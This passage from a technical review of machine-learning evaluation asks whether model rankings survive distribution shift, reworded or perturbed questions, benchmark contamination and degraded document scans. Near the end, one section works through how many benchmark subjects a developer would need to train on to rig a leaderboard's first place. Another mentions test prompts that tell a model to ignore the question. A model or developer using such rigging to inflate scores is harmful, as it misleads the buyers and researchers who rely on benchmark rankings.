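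Within nearly every network, the ordinary classifiers that scored higher on the familiar hospitals scored lower on the new one, although their ID scores differed little. The more varied set covered a wider range and clearly showed OOD accuracy rising with ID accuracy at first, then falling as ID accuracy rose further.

Teney and colleagues then reproduced the earlier result from their own data. They kept only the classifiers trained for ten passes and plotted all ten networks together. The downward trend disappeared, and the points formed a vertical band. The networks differed so much in overall accuracy at the new hospital that pooling them hid the trade-off within each one.

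A buyer who compares one finished version of each product is in much the same position as someone looking at the pooled plot, where the ID score gives almost no information about performance at the new hospital but the correlation doesn't reverse. The falling trend matters more to the vendor. A vendor that trains many versions and keeps the one with the best ID score may discard the versions that would have worked best elsewhere, and the buyer never sees them.

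Teney and colleagues found inverse patterns on four of five further datasets. In one of these, models sort abstracts of scientific preprints into 172 categories, and the standard and shifted tests come from different periods. The trade-off appeared there between training methods as well as within them, so it could affect a comparison of finished models. Another dataset, Waterbirds, is artificial. Its designers paired birds with backgrounds and reversed the pairing in the test, so an inverse pattern there confirms the mechanism but gives little evidence of how often it occurs naturally.

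### Wrong labels in the training data

Experiments that deliberately add spurious cues don't always reverse the ranking. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) found in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that whether it reverses can depend on errors in the training labels.

They first used coloured handwritten digits. The task was to tell whether a digit was below five, and its colour was correlated with the answer. They corrupted some of the training labels and trained small networks until these reproduced every label, including the wrong ones. The OOD test set had correct labels and a weaker correlation between colour and answer. Networks with higher ID accuracy also had higher OOD accuracy when few training labels were wrong, but lower OOD accuracy when many were.

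A second experiment used satellite images in which the region was linked to the type of object. Sanyal and colleagues trained more than 400 models, with these results:

| Training labels | Do the models reproduce every training label? | ID and OOD accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Yes | Rise together |
| Corrupted with probability 0.5 | Yes | Move in opposite directions |
| Corrupted with probability 0.5 | No, for example because training stopped early | Rise together, but less closely |

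In these experiments the spurious cue was necessary for the reversal but not sufficient. The models also had to memorise wrong labels.

A model can only reproduce a wrong label by using details unrelated to the task, which Sanyal and colleagues call nuisance features. For example, if one training invoice is labelled with the wrong total, the model might learn to recognise that invoice by a smudge. Relying on one such detail hardly affects accuracy on similar invoices, but a model that relies on many can lose accuracy if a new source changes them all at once.

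Their theorem makes this exact for a linear classifier. Let m be the number of nuisance features that the classifier uses, with weights between τ and M in size. Let γ measure how strongly the average shift runs against these weights, σ the randomness of the shift, and C the highest score that the classifier gives any example. If C is at most τγm, then for every example that the classifier places in the positive class, the chance that the shift flips the answer is at least 1 − e^(−Γ), with

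Γ = m(τγ − C/m)² / (2σ²M²).

For example, let all the weights be 0.1, γ = 0.5, σ = 1 and C = 2. With 50 nuisance features in use, the shift lowers the score by 2.5 on average, and at least 22% of these answers flip. With 100 features, it lowers the score by 5, and at least 98.9% flip.

More training data does not always improve OOD accuracy. In a linear simulation by Sanyal and colleagues, larger training sets always raised ID accuracy but lowered OOD accuracy when some labels were wrong. A larger set with the same error rate contains more wrong labels to memorise.

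It's unclear how much of this applies to commercial extraction systems. Corruption with probability 0.5 is extreme, and the theorem assumes a shift that runs against the model's weights. But fine-tuning a model on an archive of old records until it reproduces all of them, including the typing errors, would meet the condition that mattered most in the satellite experiment.

### Common and rare subgroups

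In the two-cue model, position fails for every new supplier, but in practice a cue usually works in some cases and fails in others. *Understanding Domain Generalization* (2024) simulates this by letting the spurious attribute match the label in a share γ of the training examples. With two labels, this gives two large groups where the cue works and two small groups where it fails. A shifted test set can contain the same four groups in different proportions.

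*Accuracy on the Curve* (Liang, Mao and colleagues, 2023) studied such changes with 500 models on each of six image datasets. In the basic setup, a majority group made up 90% of the training data and a minority group 10%, while the shifted test contained equal numbers of both. In one dataset, the majority group was cats indoors and dogs outdoors.

The models' accuracies formed a curve instead of a straight line. Liang and colleagues call it a moon shape, and it is clearest in a plot of majority accuracy against minority accuracy. Along part of the curve, models that did better on the majority did consistently worse on the minority. The curve kept its shape across architectures, training lengths and settings, and for models with and without pretraining. It was most pronounced on the three datasets with a spurious cue and only slight on the three where the minority was just rare. In controlled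 experiments, a stronger cue produced a stronger bend, which supports the view that the cue causes the bend.

With these proportions, such a trade-off reverses the ranking whenever the loss on the minority is between one and nine times the gain on the majority. If one model is g points better than another on the majority and l points worse on the minority, its ID accuracy is higher when 0.9g exceeds 0.1l, and its OOD accuracy is lower when l exceeds g. For example, a model that gains 5 points on printed forms and loses 20 on handwritten ones scores 2.5 points higher on the standard mix and 7.5 points lower on an equal mix.

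Liang and colleagues also found that accuracy estimates based on agreement between models are systematically too high when there is a spurious cue, which fits the later results of Yu and colleagues.

### Searching for the examples on which better models do worse

If reversals occur in subgroups, a shifted test that mixes many subgroups could hide them. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, looked for such subgroups without deciding beforehand what they would be. Their method, OODSelect, works as follows:

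1. Train many different models on the same ID data and measure each one's ID accuracy.
2. Run every model on every OOD example and record whether the answer is right.
3. Fix a subset size S, and search for the S examples on which accuracy has the lowest correlation with ID accuracy across models, with both on the probit scale.
4. Measure the correlation on that subset again with models that the search did not use.

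There are too many possible subsets to try them all, so OODSelect gives every example a weight between 0 and 1 and adjusts the weights gradually, with a penalty that keeps their sum near S. The search uses 60% of the models, the choice among its results uses another 20%, and the reported correlations come from the last 20%.

Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues trained 710 to 4,200 models per task. The image models ranged from old convolutional networks to newer vision transformers, and the text models from BERT to GPT-2. For each test set, the table gives the largest subset they found with a Pearson correlation r of −0.3 or lower on the probit scale, along with Spearman's ρ.

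| OOD test set | All examples | Subset | r, all | r, subset | ρ, all | ρ, subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 71,433 | 55,000 (77%) | 0.85 | −0.46 | 0.84 | −0.32 |
| Online comments, toxic or not | 52,823 | 25,000 (47%) | 0.98 | −0.96 | 0.90 | −0.73 |
| Tissue slides, hospital 5 | 146,722 | 60,000 (41%) | 0.80 | −0.62 | 0.48 | 0.28 |
| Objects in another photo collection | 2,656 | 800 (30%) | 0.95 | −0.33 | 0.61 | −0.43 |
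| Tissue slides, hospital 4 | 129,838 | 35,000 (27%) | 0.99 | −0.54 | 0.81 | −0.28 |
| Wildlife at another camera | 6,122 | 1,500 (25%) | 0.89 | −0.40 | 0.60 | −0.54 |
| Sketches of objects | 3,929 | 250 (6%) | 0.81 | −0.30 | 0.67 | 0.35 |

The comments are the clearest case, because the models that did better on the standard test mostly did worse on nearly half of them. The sketches and hospital 5 are much weaker cases. Spearman's ρ stays positive for both, so a few models with extreme scores may be making r negative. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues write that rank correlations leave their conclusions unchanged, which holds for five of the seven test sets at these subset sizes but not for these two. Several of the values near −0.3 are also less than two standard errors from zero.

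### The chest X-rays

The chest X-ray task is to decide whether an image shows any abnormality. The 1,800 models were trained on four public collections, and the OOD images came from MIMIC-CXR, a large collection from a single institution. The correlation for the subset of 55,000 images is uncertain because the paper's full results give −0.46 but one of its plots gives −0.60. The reversal is much stronger for the subset of 50,000 images (70% of the total), where r = −0.83 and ρ = −0.87.

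If the scores are roughly jointly normal, these rank correlations imply that someone choosing between two models by ID accuracy would pick the worse one about 18% of the time on all the images and about 84% of the time on the 50,000 selected images.

Both figures can be true of the same test because models with better ID accuracy do much better on the remaining 30% of the images. For example, if such a model loses 1 point on the selected 70% and gains 5 points on the rest, its overall accuracy changes by −0.7 + 1.5 = +0.8 points, so it ranks higher.

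In the 55,000-image subset, 39% of images showed no abnormalities, compared with 38% in the full set, so a different mix of answers doesn't explain the reversal. Pleural conditions, which affect the lining of the lungs, were more common in the subset, at 68% compared with 61%. The two sets also differed in sex, race and the presence of support devices. A spurious cue may be related to one of these differences, but this comparison isn't enough to identify it.

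MIT EECS's *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, a university news article about the study, quotes co-author Marzyeh Ghassemi as saying that the best model on average "could be the worst model" for 6 to 75% of the new data. The correlations support a weaker claim, that models that did better in-distribution tended to do worse on these images. They don't show that the top model came last or how many points it lost.

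### Would such a search always find something?

The test on unused models rules out the simplest version of the objection that a search through 71,433 images could find a bad subset for any set of models. If better models were at least as likely as weaker ones to get each image right, the search could still pick images on which the better models happened to fail. But other good models would have no reason to fail on the same images, so the correlation would turn positive again for the unused models. It stayed negative, so some images must be systematically more likely to be misclassified by better ID models.

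Similar architectures might share the same accidents, so Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues also searched with some families of models and tested with others. The reversal became weaker but did not disappear. They made three further comparisons:

- Random subsets of the chest X-rays, unless very small, kept a strong positive correlation, of about 0.84 for 10,000 images.
- The 10,000 X-rays that models most often got wrong gave −0.37, compared with −0.99 for the 10,000 that OODSelect chose. Difficulty alone therefore doesn't account for the result. For the smallest subsets this comparison is uninformative, probably because every model fails on all the hardest images and there is no variation left to correlate.
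- Choosing the images that looked least like the training images, as measured by a separate network, often gave positive correlations. An image can thus look very unusual without upsetting the ranking.

None of this tests the subsets on new images, because the search and the final measurement used different models but the same images. A hospital can't infer that its next 1,000 patients will include a similar group, or recognise the group in advance, unless someone can describe it. Automatic descriptions of the selected wildlife photographs mentioned frost, motion blur and glare, but Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues found the automatic method inconsistent.

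The size of a subset can also be misleading. An image that every model gets right adds the same amount to every model's accuracy, so it leaves the ranking unchanged. OODSelect can therefore enlarge a subset with such images with little effect on the correlation. If a subset contains 77% of the images, a much smaller number of them could be causing the reversal.

For people choosing among general-purpose models, the most relevant result is that the correlation was positive when Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues tested vision-language models without training them on the ID data. On the selected examples from five of the tasks, the correlation between ID and OOD accuracy ranged from 0.62 to 1.00. The researchers warn against reading this as robustness, because both sets may be new to these models, or the models may have seen both in training. But the result fits the two-cue model, because the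 selected images are hard for models that learned the shortcuts of one training set, and a model trained on other data may have different shortcuts.

### Do popular benchmarks contain harmful shifts?

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that a test with a tight rising line is misspecified, meaning that it doesn't measure the kind of robustness it is supposed to measure. On a good test of robustness to spurious cues, they reason, models that gained ID accuracy from such a cue would lose OOD accuracy, and the line would disappear. Most of the leading OOD datasets they examined still showed the line. Researchers often take accuracy on the line as a sign that spurious cues do little harm in practice, but if this argument is right, the line isn't evidence of that.

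An earlier workshop paper, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, requires a suitable test to reverse the non-causal cue or make it much weaker relative to the noise. The two-cue table shows why a small change isn't enough. If position keeps half its strength, the systems that give it a weight of 0.5 or 1 score higher on both tests than the one that ignores it.

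Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) gives the example of a model trained to detect collapsed lungs in X-rays. Many of the images showed a chest tube, which doctors insert after the diagnosis, and the model learned to detect the tube. It could keep a high score at a new hospital that also X-rays treated patients, but it would fail on untreated patients, who most need the diagnosis.

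Other researchers have described the same gap. *OoD Bench* (2022) distinguishes shifts that bring new kinds of input from shifts that change the link between a cue and the label, and notes that most work had used datasets dominated by the first kind. *Spawrious* (2023) makes a similar point about a satellite dataset whose test images come from later years but don't reverse the correlations in the training data.

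One good defense of these benchmarks is that their datasets record shifts that actually happen. If a change of hospital or camera seldom reverses how a cue relates to the label, then the positive correlation reflects real conditions, and a benchmark full of reversals would prepare models for a rare case. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) offers some support. It found that special training methods significantly outperformed ordinary training only when the researchers made the spurious correlation extreme, and even then those methods did poorly compared with a model that ignored the cue.

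Models also fail for reasons unrelated to a reversed cue. *Understanding out-of-distribution accuracies through quantifying difficulty of test samples* (2022) attributes much of the drop in accuracy on shifted sets to a larger share of images that models easily confuse. A benchmark can measure this drop even if every model stays on the line. The absence of a line also doesn't make a test useful, since a test with random labels would show no line.

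A rising line also does not prove that a benchmark lacks reversed cues. In the two-cue model, systems that put the same weight on position lie on a rising line even when that cue has fully reversed. The line may therefore appear because the models are too similar, which is what Teney and colleagues found when they varied the models more widely. Average scores can also hide a reversal. OODSelect found subsets of examples on which models with better ID performance tend to do worse, even inside the tests with the tightest lines, so at least some popular benchmarks contain such examples. Reporting scores for separate groups of examples would expose some of these failures without a new dataset, provided that someone knows which groups to separate.

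## Language and vision-language models on altered questions and unusual inputs

Researchers who test image classifiers usually know the training data, so they can tell which test images come from the same source. Outsiders can't do this for most large language models, which learn from text from across the internet. The companies behind the leading commercial models don't disclose that text. An odd-looking question may resemble thousands of training examples, and a standard exam question may be in the training data with its answer. In-distribution (ID) and out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy therefore have no clear meaning for these models.

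Researchers instead change a benchmark in a known way, by rewording the questions, shuffling the answer options, replacing names and numbers, or writing new questions of the same kind. Some researchers collect pictures or passages in which a familiar cue points to the wrong answer. These methods test the claim that models keep their order, though they can't prove that an input is new to a model. If the difficulty stays the same and two models swap places by more than chance would explain, at least one of them depended on details of the original test.

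### Reworded questions

Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025) found in *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* that rewording benchmark questions lowers models' scores but hardly changes their ranking. They ran 34 models on six multiple-choice benchmarks covering science, general knowledge, common sense and reading comprehension. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, wrote five paraphrases of almost every question, about 53,000 in all. The researchers then picked one of the six versions of each question (the original or a paraphrase) at random, scored every model, and repeated this 1,000 times.

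Most models did worse on these mixed versions. On MMLU, an exam-style test in 57 subjects, 28 of the 34 models scored clearly higher with the original wording. On average, a model's answer changed with the wording on 15% to 30% of questions, depending on the benchmark. Yet Kendall's τ between the original and reworded rankings was above 0.9 on all six benchmarks, so fewer than about 5% of model pairs changed order.

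The models' average accuracy ranges from 24%, which is no better than guessing, to 87%, and this wide range raises τ. The top five models are within four points of one another, so a high τ over all 34 is weak evidence that those five keep their order. About one question in six kept its original wording in each draw, which also makes the two rankings slightly more alike.

Rewording questions can change the ranking of models whose scores are closer together. In the position paper *AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability*, Jo and Wilson (2026) tested seven small open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families on eight simple tasks, such as choosing which of two statements is sarcastic or which word comes first in the alphabet. For each question, they drew 20 rewordings from a pool of about 150 per task. Most of these changed the instructions rather than the substance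 of the question. In some tasks, they also reordered the options.

Scores on the original wording differed from the average over rewordings by up to 15 points, in both directions. On a rhyming task, one Llama model did better with the rewordings, while a Qwen and a Gemma model did better with the original. On a task about causes and intentions, a smaller Qwen model and a smaller Gemma model each beat a larger model from the same family on the original wording, but scored lower than it on the rewordings. These differences are probably due to the wording, because each score averages 20 answers to each of 146 questions, which leaves an error of only about one point from chance variation in the answers.

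Jo and Wilson explain such results by splitting the score on question i into three parts:

φᵢ = θᵢ + s(xᵢ) + εᵢ,

where θᵢ is the model's real performance on the question, s(xᵢ) is the shift due to the wording xᵢ, and εᵢ is random error. A benchmark normally has one wording per question, and the same people or the same software write all of them. The wording shifts may then point the same way for a given model. Adding more questions in the same style reduces the random error but leaves the shift, so a benchmark of 10,000 questions can give a very precise ranking that holds only for its own style. Averaging over many wordings reduces the shift too, if the wordings resemble those that users actually write.

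Their short follow-up with GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, two OpenAI models from 2025, found shifts of up to about 8 points on a film recommendation task. The shifts were somewhat larger on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

### Shuffled answer options

Alzahrani, Alyahya and colleagues (2024) found in *When Benchmarks are Targets* that shuffling the options in multiple-choice questions can move a model several places in the ranking, although their order shouldn't matter. They compared 11 open models on three MMLU subjects, after checking by hand that no answer depended on its position, as "both A and B" does.

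Yi-6b fell from third place to ninth as its accuracy dropped from 41.3% to 33.0%. Llama2-13b-chat gained 6 points, and the top two models kept their places. The published accuracies imply that 12 of the 55 pairs of models changed order, a reversal rate of 22%. (The paper's agreement score of 0.564 looks worse than this, because Alzahrani and colleagues define the score on a scale from 0 to 1. But the value matches ordinary τ, which runs from −1 to 1.)

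The three subjects contain only a few hundred questions, so a gap of one or two points between neighbouring models means little. Yi-6b's loss of 8 points is harder to attribute to chance, and its rank was also unstable on the full MMLU, which has 14,042 questions. It fell to seventh or eighth place when Alzahrani and colleagues replaced the letters A to D with rare symbols, or when they scored each option separately without showing the others. Mistral-7b, a model of similar size, never moved more than two places. Alzahrani and colleagues suspect that some models have overfitted to the benchmark's format, but they can't check this without the training data.

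Extraction systems don't choose between lettered options, so this weakness may not affect them. But it means that a model's rank on a multiple-choice leaderboard partly reflects how well it handles a format that extraction doesn't use.

### New arithmetic questions

GSM8K is a set of about 8,500 grade-school arithmetic word problems that OpenAI published in 2021. By 2024 the best models solved over 95% of them, and researchers suspected that some models had trained on the test questions. As Recht and colleagues had done for ImageNet, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) checked this with a new test set in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*. They paid people to write 1,205 new problems, called GSM1k, without help from any language model.

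The new problems were designed to be as difficult as the old ones. People asked to pick out one new problem from among four old ones succeeded 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.1 old problems or 4.4 new ones, so the new set was, if anything, slightly easier.

Some models nevertheless lost up to 8% on the new problems. Almost every model in the Phi and Mistral families did worse on them, while the leading GPT, Claude and Gemini models did about as well as on the original ones. On the rebuilt ImageNet, every model lost accuracy and the order hardly changed. The losses on GSM1k were uneven, and uneven losses can change a ranking, because a model that loses 8 points falls behind a rival that started 7 points lower and loses nothing. Zhang and colleagues also tested several little-known models from near the top of a public leaderboard,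 and many did substantially worse on the new problems.

Memorisation probably explains part of the gap. Models that were more likely to generate the text of the GSM8K test questions tended to lose more accuracy on GSM1k (Spearman's ρ of about 0.6). But even the models that lost most could still solve new problems. Phi-2, for example, lost 6% but solved more than half of GSM1k.

In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 GSM8K questions into templates and filled each one with 50 different combinations of names and numbers. Most of the 25 models they tested did worse on the altered versions, although the drop was negligible for GPT-4o. Changing the numbers lowered accuracy more than changing the names did. Adding a clause that sounded relevant but didn't affect the answer lowered accuracy by up to 65%. They concluded that the models were imitating solutions from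 their training data rather than reasoning.

Part of their evidence was that scores varied across the 50 sets of altered questions. Gemma2-9B's best and worst scores differed by more than 12 points. Chance alone could produce a gap that large. If a model has an 85% chance of solving each question, its best and worst scores on 50 sets of 100 questions will typically differ by about 16 points, even though all the sets are equally hard.

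*The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez, 2026) re-examined the drop in 20 of the open models. A model that can't solve one version of a question will probably fail many of the others, so fifty versions don't count as fifty independent questions. Długosz and colleagues therefore used a statistical model in which each template has its own difficulty. Only 8 of the 20 language models then showed a significant difference between original and altered questions. The altered questions also contained larger numbers, and after allowing for this, the difference was no longer significant in four of the eight.

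This weakens the case that altered questions expose a general inability to reason. The other models may still have had a small drop in accuracy, which 100 original questions are too few to detect. Długosz and colleagues also left out the test with the irrelevant clause, which is the closest to document work because a loan file contains many amounts that seem relevant but aren't the one the register needs.

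### Contamination and training for the test

Contamination is the presence of test questions in a model's training data. It can happen by accident, because benchmarks and discussions of them are on the internet. Developers can also include benchmark data on purpose, which Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026) call benchmark-specific training in *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*. Either can raise a model's rank without making it better at other inputs. When Lunardi and colleagues paraphrased benchmark questions, they found a possible sign of contamination: the original wording tended to give more models an advantage on older benchmarks than on newer ones. With only six benchmarks, this trend wasn't statistically significant.

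Gordienko and colleagues calculated how many parts of a benchmark a developer would have to train on to reach first place. The answer depends on how the leaderboard combines the parts. If it ranks models by mean score over m subjects, the developer should choose the subjects where the model has the most room to improve. The number needed is the smallest k for which

G₁ + G₂ + … + Gₖ ≥ m · Δ,

where G₁, G₂ and so on are the possible gains from largest to smallest, and Δ is the leader's advantage in mean score. Suppose a model averages 75% on 57 subjects and the leader averages 80%. The model needs 57 × 5 = 285 more points in total. If it scores 40% on its weakest subjects, each of these can add 60 points, so training on five of them is enough.

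A leaderboard can instead use the mean win rate, which is the share of models that a given model matches or beats on each subject, averaged across subjects. A model that jumps from 40% to 100% on one subject then gains only according to how many rivals it overtakes. Under another rule, pairwise majority, a model ranks first if it matches or beats each rival on at least half of the subjects. The table shows how many subjects or tasks the median model would need.

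| Ranking rule | MMLU: 57 subjects, 22 models | BIG-Bench Hard: 24 tasks, 4,507 models |
|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 16 (28%) | 13 (54%) |
| Median score | 23 (40%) | 12 (50%) |
| Pairwise majority | 29 (51%) | 12 (50%) |
| Mean win rate | 44.5 (78%) | 22 (92%) |

Models that are already near the top need less training to reach first place. When models are ranked on MMLU by mean score, 3 of the 22 could be first after training on at most five subjects, including the model that already led. When they are ranked by mean win rate, only the existing leader could.

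The calculation assumes the best case for the developer, in which training on a subject gives a perfect score there and does no harm elsewhere. In practice, leaked questions may help only a little and can lower other scores. The calculation is also not evidence that any particular developer has trained this way, but it does show why a small lead in mean score is weak evidence of broad ability. Where a leaderboard publishes scores by subject, a buyer can check whether the lead comes from most of the subjects or only a few.

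### Pictures with a misleading cue

*Escaping the SpuriVerse* (Yang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) collects cases in which a spurious cue misleads vision-language models. For example, a model may say it is raining because someone in the picture is holding an umbrella, even though the sun is visible.

Nobody can list all the spurious correlations in a training set of this size, so Yang and colleagues started from mistakes:

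1. They collected 11,225 questions that GPT-4o had answered wrongly on existing benchmarks.
2. GPT-4o picked out 1,717 errors that a misleading cue might explain, and human reviewers accepted 194 of them.
3. For each of these, an image generator made ten pictures with the cue and ten without it, all with the same correct answer.
4. Yang and colleagues kept the 124 cases in which the cue lowered the accuracy of at least one of three commercial models by 30 points or more.

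They then tested 15 models on the 124 real pictures, the 1,240 generated pictures with the cue, and 1,240 ordinary pictures from the same benchmarks. The table gives the percentage accuracy of seven of the models. Guessing would score 40.7% on the pictures with a misleading cue.

| Model | Ordinary pictures | Generated, misleading cue | Real, misleading cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 85.5 | 50.0 | 29.0 |
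| GPT-4o | 82.7 | 47.0 | 15.3 |
| o4-mini | 82.0 | 51.5 | 33.1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 80.6 | 34.6 | 20.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 32B | 77.6 | 42.4 | 37.9 |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 73.1 | 42.6 | 37.9 |
| LLaVA 1.5 | 64.0 | 24.6 | 21.0 |

Scores clearly did not hold up on the misleading pictures, where every model lost at least 30 points on both the generated and the real ones. The ranking held up much better on the generated pictures than on the real ones. Across all 15 models, about 19% of model pairs changed order between the ordinary and the generated pictures, and the same three models led on both. Between the ordinary and the real misleading pictures, 48% of pairs changed order, close to what two unrelated rankings would give. Llama 3.2 11B ranked twelfth on the ordinary pictures but tied for first on the real misleading ones.

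For the real pictures, Yang and colleagues used only questions that GPT-4o had got wrong, which exaggerates the reversal rate. GPT-4o was bound to do badly, and models that make similar mistakes probably scored lower too. Without GPT-4o, the reversal rate is still about 42%. Some of these reversals are due to chance, because a score on 124 pictures has a standard error of about four points and many of the models' scores are closer together than that. The generated pictures give a steadier ranking, although they cover the same 124 cues and are simpler than real scenes.

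Yang and colleagues also trained one model, Qwen2.5-VL 7B, on generated pictures with misleading cues. Its accuracy on real pictures with other misleading cues rose from 35.2% to 78.4%, but its performance on ordinary pictures fell by 14%, so a general leaderboard would rank it lower after this training. The two-cue model predicts this kind of trade-off.

### Whether a second dataset reveals shortcuts

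Researchers often check a model's robustness by testing it on a second dataset, but the same shortcuts may work on both datasets. Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025), in *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?*, examined this problem for extractive question answering, in which a model copies the answer from a passage. This is the language task closest to field extraction. They used models trained only on SQuAD, a dataset of questions about Wikipedia passages, so it is clear which data are in-distribution (ID) and which are out-of-distribution (OOD).

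Earlier research had identified several shortcuts that question-answering models use, such as choosing a phrase because it is near words from the question. Štefánik and colleagues measured five of them. For each shortcut, they split the SQuAD validation questions into those where the shortcut gives the right answer and those where it doesn't, and measured how much less accurate each model was on the second group. They then ranked the models by average reliance on shortcuts and compared this ranking with the rankings by accuracy on five other datasets.

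The agreement depended heavily on the dataset. Kendall's τ was 0.81 for TriviaQA, 0.76 for AdversarialQA and 0.75 for NewsQA, but only 0.25 for SearchQA and 0.09 for Natural Questions. It was 0.70 for the ordinary SQuAD validation set. Choosing between two models by their accuracy on Natural Questions would therefore select the one that relies more on shortcuts about 46% of the time, compared with 15% for the SQuAD validation set. The SQuAD set has an advantage in this comparison because Štefánik and colleagues measured the shortcuts on the same questions.

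Shared shortcuts explain part of the failure. Models trained on SearchQA or TriviaQA relied on SQuAD's shortcuts about five times as much as a model trained on SQuAD, so those shortcuts must also work in the other two datasets. But TriviaQA was still the best of the five datasets for detecting them, so a dataset can contain many shortcuts and still rank models well. Štefánik and colleagues suspect that the cause is the unusual layout of SearchQA and Natural Questions, because a model's score may mostly reflect how well it handles that layout.

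This qualifies the finding of Wenzel and colleagues that accuracy on one shifted dataset often predicts accuracy on another better than in-distribution accuracy does. A second bank's statements must have their totals in a different place from the first bank's to be a useful test of whether a system reads the labels beside the amounts.

### Drops and order changes in newer models

Stray characters around a question now lower the scores of the strongest models tested only slightly, but typing errors still lower them by several points, and small changes still alter the ranking of open models. The broadest evidence comes from *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026), which applied many kinds of alteration to eight public benchmarks. The commercial models it tested were GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, both from 2025. None of these studies tested the leading models of late 2026.

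The table shows the percentage points lost by each of five of the models, averaged over six multiple-choice benchmarks. Each figure is for the most harmful alteration of its kind, so a typical alteration would do less damage. Padding means extra characters, such as quotation marks or blank lines, before and after the question.

| Model | Typing and spacing errors | Padding | Added context | Paraphrase |
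|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3 32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

The improvement is clearest for padding, which caused a loss of more than 20 points for a small open model but less than two for the commercial ones. Typing errors show hardly any improvement, with losses of 6.5 to 9.4 points across all the models. The paraphrases may understate the problem, because GPT-4o wrote them and may have made the questions clearer. GPT-5 would probably do better with its normal reasoning, but reasoning doesn't eliminate the losses. When Claude Opus 4.5 reasoned step by step, its average loss from three kinds of text error fell only from 2.8 to 2.4 points.

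Romanou and colleagues also ranked six open models on each task before and after each alteration. A single alteration changed the ranking in 63% of cases, but this includes changes as small as a swap between neighbours, which leaves Spearman's ρ at 0.94. When the prompt contained no worked examples, ρ averaged 0.87 to 0.91 after splitting words or adding spaces around punctuation, and 0.63 to 0.67 after padding with quotation marks or blank lines. One of the six models falling three places would give about the same ρ as the padding did. Including worked examples in the prompt made the rankings more stable.

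They didn't report such rankings for the commercial models. But the losses in the table differ enough that models with close scores could change order. The worst paraphrases lowered GPT-5's score by about five points more than Claude Opus 4.5's, so if GPT-5 led by less than that on the original questions, its lead could disappear.

Average losses can also hide particular kinds of failure. In *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, Golsefid (2026) made 4,473 altered versions of the 100 problems behind GSM-Symbolic, in seven families with five levels each. Golsefid tested o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o mini and Phi-4-mini, and recorded the lowest level at which each model's accuracy fell below 80% of its own score on the unaltered problems.

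The stronger models performed well despite rewording, noise and format changes. GPT-4o mini failed when the problem contained extra material, but Gemini 2.5 Flash had no trouble with it. All four models reached the failure threshold when the problem included conflicting instructions, such as an order to ignore the question.

In one of the seven families, the altered problem had no valid answer, and the correct response was to say so. The models did this reliably when essential information was missing or the problem cited invented evidence. When the problem had an impossible premise, all of them tended to calculate an answer anyway. A field list can contain a false premise too, such as a field for the co-borrower's income when the application has only one borrower. A benchmark in which every question has an answer can't show whether a system would leave that field empty.

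## Document parsers on clean pages and on degraded copies

Rewording a question may make it easier or harder, so a change in score can have several causes. Tests of document parsers avoid most of this problem by changing only the image. Researchers take a clean digital page, print it or show it on a screen, and scan or photograph it. The words, tables and answer key stay the same, so if a parser does worse on the copy, the way the page was captured is almost certainly the reason.

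### OmniDocBench and its scores

Most of these tests start from OmniDocBench, the most widely used public benchmark for document parsing. To build it, Ouyang, Qu and colleagues (*OmniDocBench*, 2025) sampled 6,000 pages that looked different from one another from over 200,000 PDFs, then chose 981 by hand. The pages come from academic papers, books, textbooks, magazines, newspapers, handwritten notes, financial reports, slides and exam papers. Software drafted the answer key, and people corrected it character by character. Version 1.5 has 1,355 pages (*MinerU2.5*, 2025). The nine page types don't include loan applications, pay slips or invoices.

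The scoring program splits a parser's output into text, tables and formulas, matches each piece to the answer key and scores each match. For text it uses the edit distance: the number of characters to insert, delete or replace to get the correct text, divided by the length of the longer of the two texts. The table score treats a table as a tree of rows and cells and counts edits in a similar way. The formula score compares the formulas as they look when displayed. Since version 1.5,

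overall score = ( 100 · (1 − text edit distance) + table score + formula score ) / 3.

On scanned pages, for example, the parser MinerU2.5-Pro has a text edit distance of 0.040, a table score of 90.57 and a formula score of 89.77. The edit distance converts to a text score of (1 − 0.040) × 100 = 96.0, so the overall score is (96.0 + 90.57 + 89.77)/3 = 92.11.

Formulas therefore make up a third of the score, though a loan file contains hardly any. Edit distance also gives every character the same weight. *How Far Is Document Parsing from Solved?* (2026) describes a shipping document on which the parser GLM-OCR misread a total of $426,370.00 as $420,370.00. On a page of 2,000 characters, that error would lower the text score by 0.05 points. A benchmark that scores named fields would count the whole amount as wrong.

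The best systems now score close to the maximum. *OvisOCR2 Technical Report* (2026) reports that a model with only 0.8 billion parameters scored 96.58 on version 1.6, which has 1,651 pages.

### Scans and photographs of the same pages

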